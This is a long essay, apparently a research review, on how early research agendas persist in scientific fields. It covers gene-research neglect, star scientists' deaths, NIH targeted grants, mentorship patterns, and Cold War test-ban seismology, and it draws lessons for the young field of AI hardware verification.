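Isserlin and colleagues had an unusually good case for judging the effect of tools. Humans have 48 nuclear receptors, proteins that respond to hormones and similar molecules. Biologists found about 30 of them at roughly the same time in the mid-1990s, without knowing what they did. Drug companies considered all of these promising and tried to make a chemical probe for each, a molecule that switches the receptor on or off so that researchers can see what changes. They succeeded with only some of the receptors.

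By 2009, eight of these newcomers had become major topics, and all eight had a high-quality probe that anybody could buy. All of the 19 most-studied receptors had such a probe, compared with 2 of the other 29. Probes that were weak or not for sale made little difference. Perhaps the companies tried harder to make probes for receptors that already looked interesting, or perhaps a receptor that is easy to target with a probe is also easier to study in other ways. Isserlin and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate cause from correlation, but point out that publications on a receptor rose after its probe came out.

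#### Findings

A surprising result can also draw researchers to a neglected gene. Three kinases with few papers in 2002 were prominent by 2009, all after geneticists linked them to human disease. Stoeger and colleagues found only six genes across the genome whose share of papers was rising sharply, and traced each rise to new evidence of medical importance. Researchers had few selective probes for ion channels, proteins that let charged particles into and out of cells, and focused instead on the channels linked to disease. Disease links first drew interest to the nuclear receptors, but tools mattered more in the long run.

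Such findings are rare partly because scientists don't follow up the clues. Modern experiments often test thousands of genes at once, and neglected genes turn up in the results. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, scientists tend to drop these genes when they summarise and write up their findings, and later studies don't go back to them.

Research on a new subject can follow the priorities of earlier research. When COVID-19 appeared, biologists quickly ran genome-wide experiments to find the human genes involved. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that the early literature mostly left out the genes these experiments identified unless researchers had already studied them for other reasons. The paper covers only the first months, and some follow-up work may have been under way. Its finding is still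 relevant to any field whose first recruits come from other fields, as those of AI verification do.

#### Funding

Isserlin and colleagues blamed grant review for some of the neglect. Applicants have to relate their proposal to existing knowledge and show preliminary results, which is hard for a protein nobody has studied. Reviewers may also dismiss the proposal as a "fishing expedition".

The later evidence suggests that changing the application rules would not be enough. Stoeger and colleagues found that spending by the US National Institutes of Health on each gene closely tracked the number of papers about it, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Yet the agency's grants for exploratory research, which don't ask for preliminary results, produced the same imbalance, with 5 per cent of genes accounting for half the papers. Funding seems to have sustained researchers' existing interests and done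 little to create new ones, although a correlation can't show which caused the other. Stoeger and colleagues also found that working on little-studied genes may put junior scientists' careers at greater risk, which would make even a well-designed grant less attractive.

Companies haven't corrected the pattern either, although a drug that works through a new protein can be very profitable, and Liebowitz and Margolis expect people who can profit from a neglected option to move everyone towards it. According to *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023), only 88 of the 339 new drugs that entered clinical trials between 2011 and 2020 acted on proteins that no earlier drug had targeted. Trials have so far covered 12 per cent of human proteins. Companies may be right to prefer proteins they understand, since failed trials are expensive, but their understanding comes from the same uneven literature.

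Gene research comes closer than any other case in the publication record to meeting the test for lock-in. One neglected alternative was the gene C1orf106, which had the second-strongest genetic link to ulcerative colitis, yet nobody followed it up until shortly before 2018. The barriers, a lack of tools and career risk, were unrelated to a gene's importance. Surveys of the whole genome, which don't depend on a gene's popularity, indicated that C1orf106 was worth studying. Stoeger and colleagues also found existing data that could help someone start work on 83 per cent of the genes that had never had a full paper.

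The early choices were mostly sensible, because biologists worked on what they could reach. The trouble was that they kept to the same topics after the technical limits lifted. For a young safety field, this suggests keeping track of which questions people dropped only because the equipment didn't exist yet. The nuclear receptors also suggest that such questions might reopen once a probe goes on sale. In AI verification, the equivalent would be a test rig or prototype device that outsiders could buy or borrow.

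### Closed circles and ageing fields

A founding cohort could also keep its agenda if its members mostly talked to each other. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to subfields whose members do this. They built two maps from 28,504 biomedical subfields, covering nearly 1.9 million papers. On one map, papers are close together if their authors work with the same people, and on the other if they deal with the same medical subjects. The researchers then measured each subfield's average distance from the papers citing it.

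Kang and colleagues counted a subfield as collapsed when its citations fell over two years by an amount in the most extreme 0.5 per cent of all such changes, and then stayed low. This happened to 4,480 subfields. Of the tenth of subfields whose ideas had spread least beyond their authors' social circle, 22.5 per cent had collapsed by the age of 20, compared with 9.1 per cent of the tenth whose ideas had spread furthest. After allowing for size, growth and citation history, they found that the odds of collapse were 74 per cent higher for subfields one standard deviation below average social spread than for those one above. Spread across medical subjects mattered less. Subfields in which eminent scientists wrote a larger share of the papers were also more likely to collapse.

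Their main example is research on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. Piero Anversa's group published a celebrated paper in 2002, which received more than half of its citations within five years. Anversa also sat on journal boards and grant review panels. Outside laboratories could not reproduce the results, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and an affiliated hospital recommended that journals retract more than 30 of the group's papers over falsified or fabricated data. By contrast, an early paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12 per cent of its citations in its first five years, but increasingly distant groups built on it, and the work led to a Nobel Prize in 2018.

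An inward-looking group may keep its agenda for some years and then lose it abruptly, which is a different danger from lock-in. Funding reacts slowly. In more than 80 per cent of the collapsed subfields, papers acknowledged new grants after the collapse. Researchers who joined just before the collapse went on to publish less than those who had joined early. The study is a limited guide to small fields. A fall in citations doesn't prove the ideas were wrong, and Kang and colleagues point out that small, dense groups may be necessary for starting risky projects. They also can't say how much of the damage comes from isolation and how much from weak findings that outsiders had good reason to ignore.

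Even so, the heart-muscle case should worry people in AI verification. The heart-muscle subfield collapsed because other laboratories could repeat its experiments. AI verification has few such checks, so a mistaken consensus might last much longer there.

Fields may also become less open to new ideas as their members age. In *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, published in *Science* in May 2026, Haochuan Cui and colleagues followed 12.5 million researchers from 1960 to 2020, as The Jerusalem Post reported. With each year of a scientist's career, the average age of the papers they cite rises by about a month. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site. Senior scientists pass the habit on through their laboratories and through peer review. Papers tend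 to cite older work after review than they did as preprints.

Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) found in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier version of the research, that fields with a larger share of scientists at least twenty years into their careers took up new topics more slowly. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, though they did not claim to have found the cause. Scientists who moved institution, changed topic or worked with younger co-authors cited newer work than those who didn't.

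These effects are fairly small for an individual. Over a forty-year career, the average age of a scientist's references rises from about eight years to twelve. The effects may also start late, as *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), which uses professors' actual ages, puts the turning point at about 41. But a young field might be affected more than these averages suggest if fellowships bring in most of its members within a few years, because those members would all have learned the field from the same few papers and would become senior at about the same time.

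Cui and colleagues' more famous claim, that older scientists do less "disruptive" work, has much weaker support. Their index scores a paper as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three later papers in the calculation can have a positive score. In Cui and colleagues' own data, the countries with the highest share of such papers are Iraq and Nigeria, at 57.5 and 56 per cent, against 26.9 per cent for China. Cui and colleagues also attributed a shift towards citing older work to the end of mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994. Larrègue and Gingras found that references had been getting older in both Britain and the United States since long before then, with no visible break. *Generalization and the Rise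 of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), which re-tests earlier findings on ageing, suggests that the index may mostly measure generalisation instead of the capacity for foundational work. The evidence that scientists cite older work as they age doesn't depend on the index, so these objections don't undermine it.

### What the counts leave out

Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to a field's research agenda. An author may cite a founding paper out of courtesy, to criticise it, or because it describes a useful technique. Larrègue and Gingras stress that there is still no accepted theory of why scientists cite what they do. Researchers could therefore keep citing a field's founders long after abandoning the founders' questions, or keep working on a question so familiar that they no longer cite its source.

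Yun, Kim and Jeong (2015), in *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution*, used digitised English books from 1800 to 2008, rather than citations, to trace scientific terms. How widely a term was used early on predicted how long it lasted, and terms that passed a certain threshold of early use lasted much longer than those just below it. Their model also suggests that ideas which spread widely but slowly tend to have more merit than those which spread widely and fast, so a quick start in a young field is a poor reason for confidence in a topic. But word use in books is still a measure of attention, and the gene studies remain closer to a direct count of what researchers chose to work on.

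Nearly all of this evidence also lacks a measure of quality. Fourie could compare articles by length, topic and author, but not by quality. The evidence is better for gene research, because genome-wide surveys give some indication of which neglected genes matter. In AI verification, nobody has an independent ranking of the questions, so a count of papers per design would not show which designs deserved more research.

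The databases contain mostly fields that succeeded at least for a while. Newman began with five papers that were already famous. Chu and Evans used subjects large enough for a commercial database to recognise as categories. Kang and colleagues built their subfields around papers by eminent scientists, so even the ones that collapsed had started well. If a founding cohort picks a question that nobody else wants to work on, it leaves a few scattered papers and no field to study. Studies of publication records may therefore overestimate how often early topics last and miss the fields whose founders did the most harm.

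## Natural experiments with leading scientists, grants and mentors

Publication records show that many early topics keep their lead, but they seldom show why. A powerful scientist may be defending the topic, funders may keep paying for it, or students may carry on with what their supervisors taught them. Natural experiments can help to distinguish these explanations, and economists have used the deaths of leading scientists in this way.

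### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants, at a median age of 61.

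For each of the 452 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues listed the papers from the last five years of life on which the scientist was the last author, the position biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. They then used a tool in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, that finds articles with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. Each listed paper and the articles similar to it made up one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers, and the tool found 72 articles similar to one of them, on how yeast forms spores. The tool does not use data on collaborations or citations, so a subfield could include people the scientist had never met. This method produced 3,076 subfields, with a median of 58 papers at the time of the scientist's death.

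For comparison, the researchers looked in the same journal and year for papers by living stars of similar age, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They built a subfield around each of those papers in the same way, which produced 31,142 comparison subfields. One match for Herskowitz's yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. The two groups of subfields had grown and shrunk similarly until the star's death, which makes it more likely that the death caused the later difference.

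After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by people who had never written with the star rose by 8.6 per cent. Former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so the 8.6 per cent rise represents more papers than the 20.7 per cent fall. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, the co-authors' 11 would fall to about 9 and everyone else's 89 would rise to about 97. The total rose by about 5 per cent, though that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. Both effects grew over time.

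The additional papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1 per cent of all biomedical papers from their year rose by 38 per cent, and the number in the next 4 per cent rose by 26 per cent. The number in the bottom three-quarters of the citation ranking hardly increased.

Most of the growth came from people with little or no earlier work in the subfield, rather than from the star's established rivals. They mostly took up the subfield's existing questions but drew on different reading. Papers that cited nothing from the subfield increased by about 14 per cent, while those that did cite such work did not increase. The new papers also relied on more recent literature. The questions therefore lasted while the people and their sources changed, which runs against the guess that methods outlast questions, although a reference list is only a rough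 guide to what a laboratory does.

Part of this result follows from how Azoulay and colleagues defined the subfields. A subfield consists of papers that resemble one of the star's papers, so if newcomers had abandoned the star's question, their work would not have counted. The study can therefore show that researchers changed their approach to a question much better than it can show that they dropped the question.

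The newcomers did not publish more in total after they moved. Their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere, so a gain for one subfield was partly a loss for others.

### What had kept newcomers out

Rejected grants and papers do not explain how these stars kept newcomers out. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three edited a journal.

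When the star's citations were above the median, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent after the star's death, compared with a statistically uncertain 4 per cent when citations were below the median. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders are reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. That is plausible, but they did not ask the outsiders. Some may have worked on something else because they expected the star to reach the results first, which would be a much less worrying reason to stay away.

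Even among subfields that had lost a very eminent star, some attracted far fewer newcomers than others. The researchers grouped these subfields by several possible barriers and compared the growth in papers by non-collaborators.

| Possible barrier | Measure | Growth where the barrier was weaker | Growth where it was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ideas and techniques | How closely the subfield's papers resemble the star's | 22% | 7% |
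| Shared ideas and techniques | Share of references that stay inside the subfield | 17% | 10% |
| Tight co-author network | How often a scientist's co-authors also write with each other | 14% | 7% |
| Influence over journals | Editorials by the star's co-authors | 16% | 9% |
| Influence over grants | Co-authors on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Hold on funding | Co-authors' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

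All six comparisons point the same way, which is some evidence, but each is weak on its own. For shared ideas and for co-author networks, the gap between the two groups is not statistically significant. The gap for grant panels is the widest, but only 1,552 subfields had a star with co-authors on those panels, against 15,338 without, and the 8 per cent fall could easily be chance. Azoulay and colleagues used the count of editorials as a stand-in because they had no usable lists of editorial boards. More fundamentally, although stars die more or less at random, tight co-author networks do not form at random. A close-knit subfield may also be difficult to learn, and that difficulty might be what keeps people out.

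The study partly meets the test for lock-in. The newcomers' ideas were a neglected alternative, and their later citations suggest they were worth pursuing. The barrier to those ideas is less certain. There is good evidence that the star's presence mattered, but only suggestive evidence for any particular reason.

In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues argue that stars hold on to their position a bit too long, but they think it quite unlikely, given what these scientists had achieved, that stars are "a net negative for scientific progress". In the published paper they add that keeping people out could even help a field at its beginning, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on each other's work. The prospect of controlling a field might also encourage people to take the risk of starting one. This part of their argument bears most directly on a founding cohort,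 but they have no data on it.

### Paying scientists to change topic

Funders can also try to redirect a field while its leaders are alive. The NIH lets most scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues targeted calls, each setting aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. According to the online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, some of these calls follow requests from Congress. NIH staff said they also used them to fund areas where the agency had no active grants.

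Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used the calls to estimate what it costs to move a scientist to a different topic. The data covered more than 20 million scientist-call pairs, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. For each pair, an algorithm scored how closely the call's text resembled the scientist's earlier papers. Scientists were more likely to apply when a call was close to their past work and when it offered more money. Myers measured the cost of moving scientists a given distance from their past work as the extra money needed to offset the drop in their chance of applying. He also accounted for larger pots attracting more competitors.

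Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation away from their current work, which is a fairly ordinary difference between one project and the next, takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be an easy next step. Switching to a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus would take four times the money, though the two projects would look similar to most people outside virology.

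The similarity between a funding call and a scientist's past work matters most for the scientists closest to the call. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a research summary from the American Economic Association, reports that being among the closest 1 per cent has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A targeted call therefore mainly selects people who were already nearly doing the work.

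In an earlier summary, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that it would take roughly $4 million to get a scientist to change direction by 30 per cent, more than any of the NIH's common grants pays. Changes of that size are nonetheless common in the data, so scientists evidently have other reasons to change direction, such as curiosity or a surprising result. The $4 million is better read as the cost of inducing the change with money alone. The estimate may also be too high. If the NIH issues calls for topics that scientists dislike for other reasons, Myers's method would count some of that dislike as a cost of changing direction.

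Myers also compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both differences faded after four to five years. The comparison gives no evidence that one round of targeted grants permanently changes what established scientists work on, although longer grants might do more.

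According to the published abstract, though, more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Myers noted in 2019 that practically no major funder paid scientists simply to change direction. Coefficient Giving's offer to match a person's salary while they work out a plan in a new area comes close to doing so.

The NIH figures are a poor guide to what it would cost to redirect researchers in a young safety field, where a recent computer science graduate may have only a laptop rather than an established biologist's laboratory of specialised equipment. At $4 million per person, Longview's planned call of $2 million to $10 million would have redirected at most two people, and it could clearly attract more. But the behaviour behind the figures is likely to be similar. If a call mostly draws people who were already close to its topic, the funder's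 first definition of that topic will have its lasting effect through the choice of people, and moving them later will be expensive.

Scientists move when the opportunities in their field change, mostly to areas close to their own. In *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, Gautheron (2023) compared the abstracts of 2,094 theoretical particle physicists from 2000–2009 with those from 2015–2019. The Large Hadron Collider, which started up in 2010, had found only what existing theory predicted, while astronomy was offering new ways to look for unknown physics. Gautheron found large movements into dark matter, especially from research on neutrinos and the electroweak force, while string theorists moved towards black holes. The physicists tended to choose new areas where they could reuse what they knew.

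Physicists whose collaborators had varied expertise changed course more, and those with large networks changed course less. These are correlations, and the sample leaves out anyone who gave up particle physics. Still, the results fit the idea that a founding cohort from several disciplines can change course later more easily than a larger one from a single discipline.

### How far students move from their mentors

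Most students start on a supervisor's topic, so training could carry an agenda into the next generation without anyone defending it. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined about 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics between 1960 and 2021. They grouped each pair's papers into topics according to which papers later authors cite together. They could then classify each of a student's topics as one of the mentor's main topics, one of the mentor's side interests, or new.

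Leaving the mentor's topics entirely was the least common pattern in all three disciplines, and few students did it, but their work did shift over time. In the first ten years of a career, the average student earned about as many citations on the mentor's main topics as on the mentor's side interests. After that, the side interests earned more than the main topics, and after about 20 years the student's own new topics did too. On this evidence, a founder's agenda would fade over a working lifetime, and the founder's side interests would last longer than the main project.

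Xing and colleagues found that students whose research moved a moderate distance from their mentor's had the most citations in the long run, while those who stayed very close or went very far had fewer. The pattern held when they measured distance by the wording of papers instead of citation patterns. Only 2 per cent of students in chemistry and neuroscience, and 5 per cent in physics, had more impact than their mentors on both the main topics and the side interests. In chemistry, about 37 per cent did better on the side interests alone. Chemists and neuroscientists who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact, while students in all three disciplines did better when they worked with more of the mentor's other collaborators.

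Earlier studies summarised by Xing and colleagues broadly agree. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) found that students whose topics diverged from their mentor's were more likely to succeed in academia. Liénard and colleagues (2018) found advantages in having mentors from different backgrounds, particularly when a postdoctoral mentor came from another discipline. However, Hill and colleagues (2025) describe a "pivot penalty", in which papers that depart sharply from a scientist's previous work receive fewer citations.

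None of these is a natural experiment. Students were not randomly assigned to topics, so confidence and ability may explain both why some left their mentor's topic and why they did well. The main comparisons by Xing and colleagues also include only researchers with long careers. They therefore leave out students who tried to become independent early and then left academia, which could make moving away from a mentor's topic look safer than it is.

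Citations measure the student's success, which may not match the field's interests. A student who moves to a distant topic and attracts few readers may be the only person testing a neglected alternative. If students follow the incentives in these figures, most won't move far from their mentors' topics, and a field with a dozen mentors will leave many topics unstudied.

Several mentors with narrow interests in different areas look like a better solution to this than mentors with very broad interests. Students of mentors who worked on many topics had less impact in the long run, perhaps because those mentors gave each student less support. AI safety fellowships usually last months instead of years, so they probably shape a researcher less than a doctorate does, unless the fellow goes on to work for the same mentor.

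### From leading scientists to founders

Even the strongest of these studies can show that a living leader holds a field back, but they reveal little about what its founders left in place. Comparing a subfield before and after a star scientist's death removes everything about the subfield that stays constant. This is the right way to measure the effect of the star's presence, but a founder's most durable influence would be one of those constants. If the first people to study a subject had defined its questions too narrowly, the questions would be just as narrow the year after a star's death as the year before, and the comparison would not detect the problem.

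A typical subfield in the study by Azoulay and colleagues was no bigger than AI hardware verification, but the two differ in the researchers and funding around them. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, many with training that would let them move into a neighbouring subfield and apply for the same NIH grants. AI verification also has large neighbours, including cryptography and computer security, and Myers's results suggest that newcomers will come from these fields. But they would be moving into a field with very few funders.

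Equipment could make entry harder still. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over a field when research needs expensive, specialised equipment, because somebody has to decide who uses it. They could test this only roughly, using subfields with many clinical trials, where the results were similar to those in other subfields. Verification researchers need access to AI chips and, for some designs, a working data centre. A founder who controls a test site might unintentionally keep newcomers out, because they would have to ask the founder for access.

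The newcomers' contribution in the biomedical subfields also grew slowly, taking about five years to make up for the papers the star's co-authors were no longer writing. A field that may have to supply negotiators with a working system within two or three years can't rely on its leaders' eventual departure to let other ideas in.

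## Two fields built to verify arms control: test-ban seismology and nuclear safeguards

Historians can look for founders' uncorrected mistakes more directly by starting from the meeting where the founders made their choice. Two fields suit this approach because governments deliberately created both to check whether other countries were keeping arms-control agreements. Test-ban seismology uses earthquake recorders to detect underground nuclear explosions. Nuclear safeguards are inspections to check that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear plants to weapons.

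### One explosion to go on

In July 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and at sea. Underground tests were much harder, because a deep enough explosion traps its radioactive debris and leaves only seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes produce those too.

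The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT). *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, mostly with paper records that outsiders rarely saw. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska, although that recording showed many other signals of similar size that day.

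The experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, should first move the ground upwards at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, so the first movement should be upwards at some stations and downwards at others.

This "first motion" method determined how large a network they thought they needed. Two young American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, required a clear first motion at five stations and calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference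 recommended a system based on his plan.

New data from further American tests in October 1958 undermined the plan within months. US seismologists concluded that background noise hid the first motion more often than they had thought, and that the Geneva system would reach its 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 100 and 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the correct number was close to zero.

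American and Soviet experts reviewed the new data together at the end of 1959. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, describes how they disagreed about almost everything, including which instruments to trust. The Americans used every reading, while the Soviets left out those from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth weakens P-waves. The American fit to the data put a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.65, and the Soviet fit put it at 4.2. The explosion would have to be distinguished from 25,000 earthquakes a year at the lower magnitude and from 3,000 at the higher one. The formula that seismologists had for Nevada by 1981 gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two.

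Barth found that each expert's position matched their nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban, and Albert Latter, who opposed one, both argued that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. Barth found no instructions telling the Americans to stress disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet experts doubted their own arguments. Experts on both sides could be sincere because the data were thin enough to support either reading.

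### Thirty times the money

In March 1959 a US government panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on basic research in seismology, plus $12 million in each of two years for experimental explosions. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Defense Department began Project Vela that September, and Vela Uniform, its branch for detecting underground tests, paid for the seismology. Some AI verification groups now cite Vela Uniform as a model.

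The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million. Barth writes that Defense Department money increased government funding for seismology research more than thirtyfold and turned a small academic discipline into "a major academic-industrial-military endeavor".

Seismologists soon learned that the founding method was unreliable, because P-waves often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell whether the ground moved up or down first. A better method used surface waves, which spread along the ground. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions whose short-period waves, the faster vibrations, were of similar size. Most of the earthquakes produced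 surface waves at least five times as large as those from any of the explosions.

Later work turned this into a standard test that compares an event's surface-wave magnitude with its body-wave magnitude, which is based on waves that travel through the Earth's interior. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have had one of about 6.1. Because magnitudes are logarithmic, the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times larger. The gap is usually much smaller, but by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963.

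The first-motion method is a good example of premature convergence. The experts settled on it after one explosion, and for the next five years negotiators considered almost nothing but P-waves. Surface waves were a neglected alternative, even though the equipment to study them already existed. Lamont had developed seismographs for slow vibrations in the early 1950s with Defense Department money, according to *Maurice Ewing, Frank Press, and the long-period seismographs at Lamont and Caltech* (2014). But nobody stopped Brune and colleagues from studying surface waves, and other seismologists took up the idea once they saw that it worked.

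The field could correct itself because it had money for more than one approach and many chances to check its answers. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

The correction came too late for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed them underground. Richards and Zavales think the belief that seismologists couldn't monitor underground tests did much to prevent a complete ban. Robert Sproull, a former director of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which ran Vela, disagreed. In the Department of Defense interview *DARPA Director Robert Sproull*, he said that in retrospect "nobody wanted an underground test ban", so the long argument over inspections was irrelevant.

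Sproull probably overstates the case, since Eisenhower, Kennedy and Khrushchev all proposed a complete ban. But the American weapons laboratories opposed one, and it seemed unlikely to win enough votes in the Senate. Better seismology in 1958 would have removed the opponents' best argument, though they might still have won.

### What grew and what shrank

Vela's greatest scientific benefit came from a network of identical sets of seismographs, which the United States installed at research institutions around the world from 1961. Vela paid about $9 million for the network, less than a twentieth of what the programme spent on seismology before 1970.

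The network eventually had more than 120 stations, though none in the Soviet Union. According to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network*, each station had six instruments, an accurate clock and a test pulse at the start and end of every record, so seismologists could compare recordings from across the network. A central archive copied the records for anyone who wanted them.

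During the 1960s, the number of earthquakes that seismologists routinely located and the precision of the locations both rose by a factor of three to five. On a map, the earthquakes formed narrow belts that outlined large, quiet areas, the plates of the Earth's crust.

The network also allowed a direct test of the new theory of plate tectonics. Ocean ridges are broken into segments, offset from each other along cracks called fracture zones. The traditional interpretation was that slip along these cracks had pulled a continuous ridge apart. Under the new theory, the sea floor was spreading outwards from each segment, so the rock along the crack should be slipping in the opposite direction. Seismologists can work out the direction of slip from where the ground first moved up and where it first moved down, provided they have good stations all around the earthquake. This first-motion method had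 failed as a way to identify small bombs, but it worked very well for large earthquakes. With the network's data, the share of inconsistent readings fell from about 20 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the results supported the new theory.

Historians still argue about whether military money damages science. An essay in the online magazine Berfrois recalls Paul Forman's claim that it had a "distorting" effect on research agendas. Seismology had so little money before the military began funding it that it is hard to name a subject researchers had to abandon. Telling explosions from earthquakes also required a better understanding of earthquakes, so the military's and the scientists' questions overlapped more than they might have in another field.

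Seismologists did neglect one useful subject, the regional waves that travel through the crust and are strongest within about 2,000 kilometres. These waves carry a lot of information about small events, but for most of the Cold War the United States had no stations inside the Soviet Union, so researchers concentrated on waves they could record from much further away. In 1962 Don Leet of Harvard pointed out that underground explosions often produced a strong P-wave but hardly any S-wave, the slower wave that follows it. Comparing the two waves was unreliable on distant recordings and became useful only in the 1990s, when seismologists applied the method carefully to regional waves.

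Regional waves meet all three criteria for lock-in. They were a neglected alternative, the lack of access to Soviet territory was a barrier unrelated to their scientific merit, and later results showed that they were worth studying. But neglecting them was hardly a mistake, since nobody could have used a method that relied on stations they weren't allowed to build. When the Soviet Union admitted foreign stations in the late 1980s and negotiators returned to a complete test ban, seismologists went back to regional waves. Biologists, by contrast, mostly kept studying familiar genes even after the technical obstacles to studying others were gone.

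The worldwide network nearly collapsed. After 1967 the Defense Department withdrew its support, and no other agency took over the full cost. By the mid-1970s, three-quarters of the stations had gone five years without a maintenance visit. A National Academies panel asked for at least $860,000 a year to keep the network going. ARPA's whole seismology budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

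The network had by then become a basic tool of earth science, but the military had funded it for another purpose, and the institutions closer to that purpose lasted longer. According to the Seismological Society of America, Defense Department agencies developed the technical basis for every American test-ban negotiation until 1994, when the Energy Department took over the research. Staff of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic array that had also received Vela money, helped design the monitoring system for the complete test ban that governments agreed to in 1996.

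### The dispute over Soviet yields

The clearest case of resistance to evidence came after the superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. American seismologists estimated the yield of a Soviet test from its magnitude, using a formula based mostly on explosions in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs more seismic energy than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore registered a higher magnitude than an American one of the same yield, and the Nevada formula overestimated Soviet yields unless seismologists subtracted the difference.

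The published formulas show how much this mattered. For Nevada, seismologists reported in 1981 that magnitude was 3.92 + 0.81 × log(yield). For Kazakhstan, a 1992 study gave 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield), so a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. The uncorrected Nevada formula converts that magnitude to about 470 kilotons.

American seismologists had good reason to expect this problem. In 1961 a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one in Nevada. In 1965 the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

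The Air Force office that estimated Soviet yields began reporting violations as soon as the two sides started observing the 150-kiloton limit in 1976. In 1977 its scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but adopted only about half the correction the data suggested. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. That was a defensible choice for a military office, but with half the correction, the published formulas give an estimate of about 265 kilotons for a test at the legal limit.

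From 1981 to 1990, US administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, but a series of reviews found no technical basis for the charge. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more of them than random error would produce.

Officials also exaggerated the uncertainty. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. Combining independent methods would also have reduced the error. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of 2, are together accurate to a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. The government never formally adopted the combined method.

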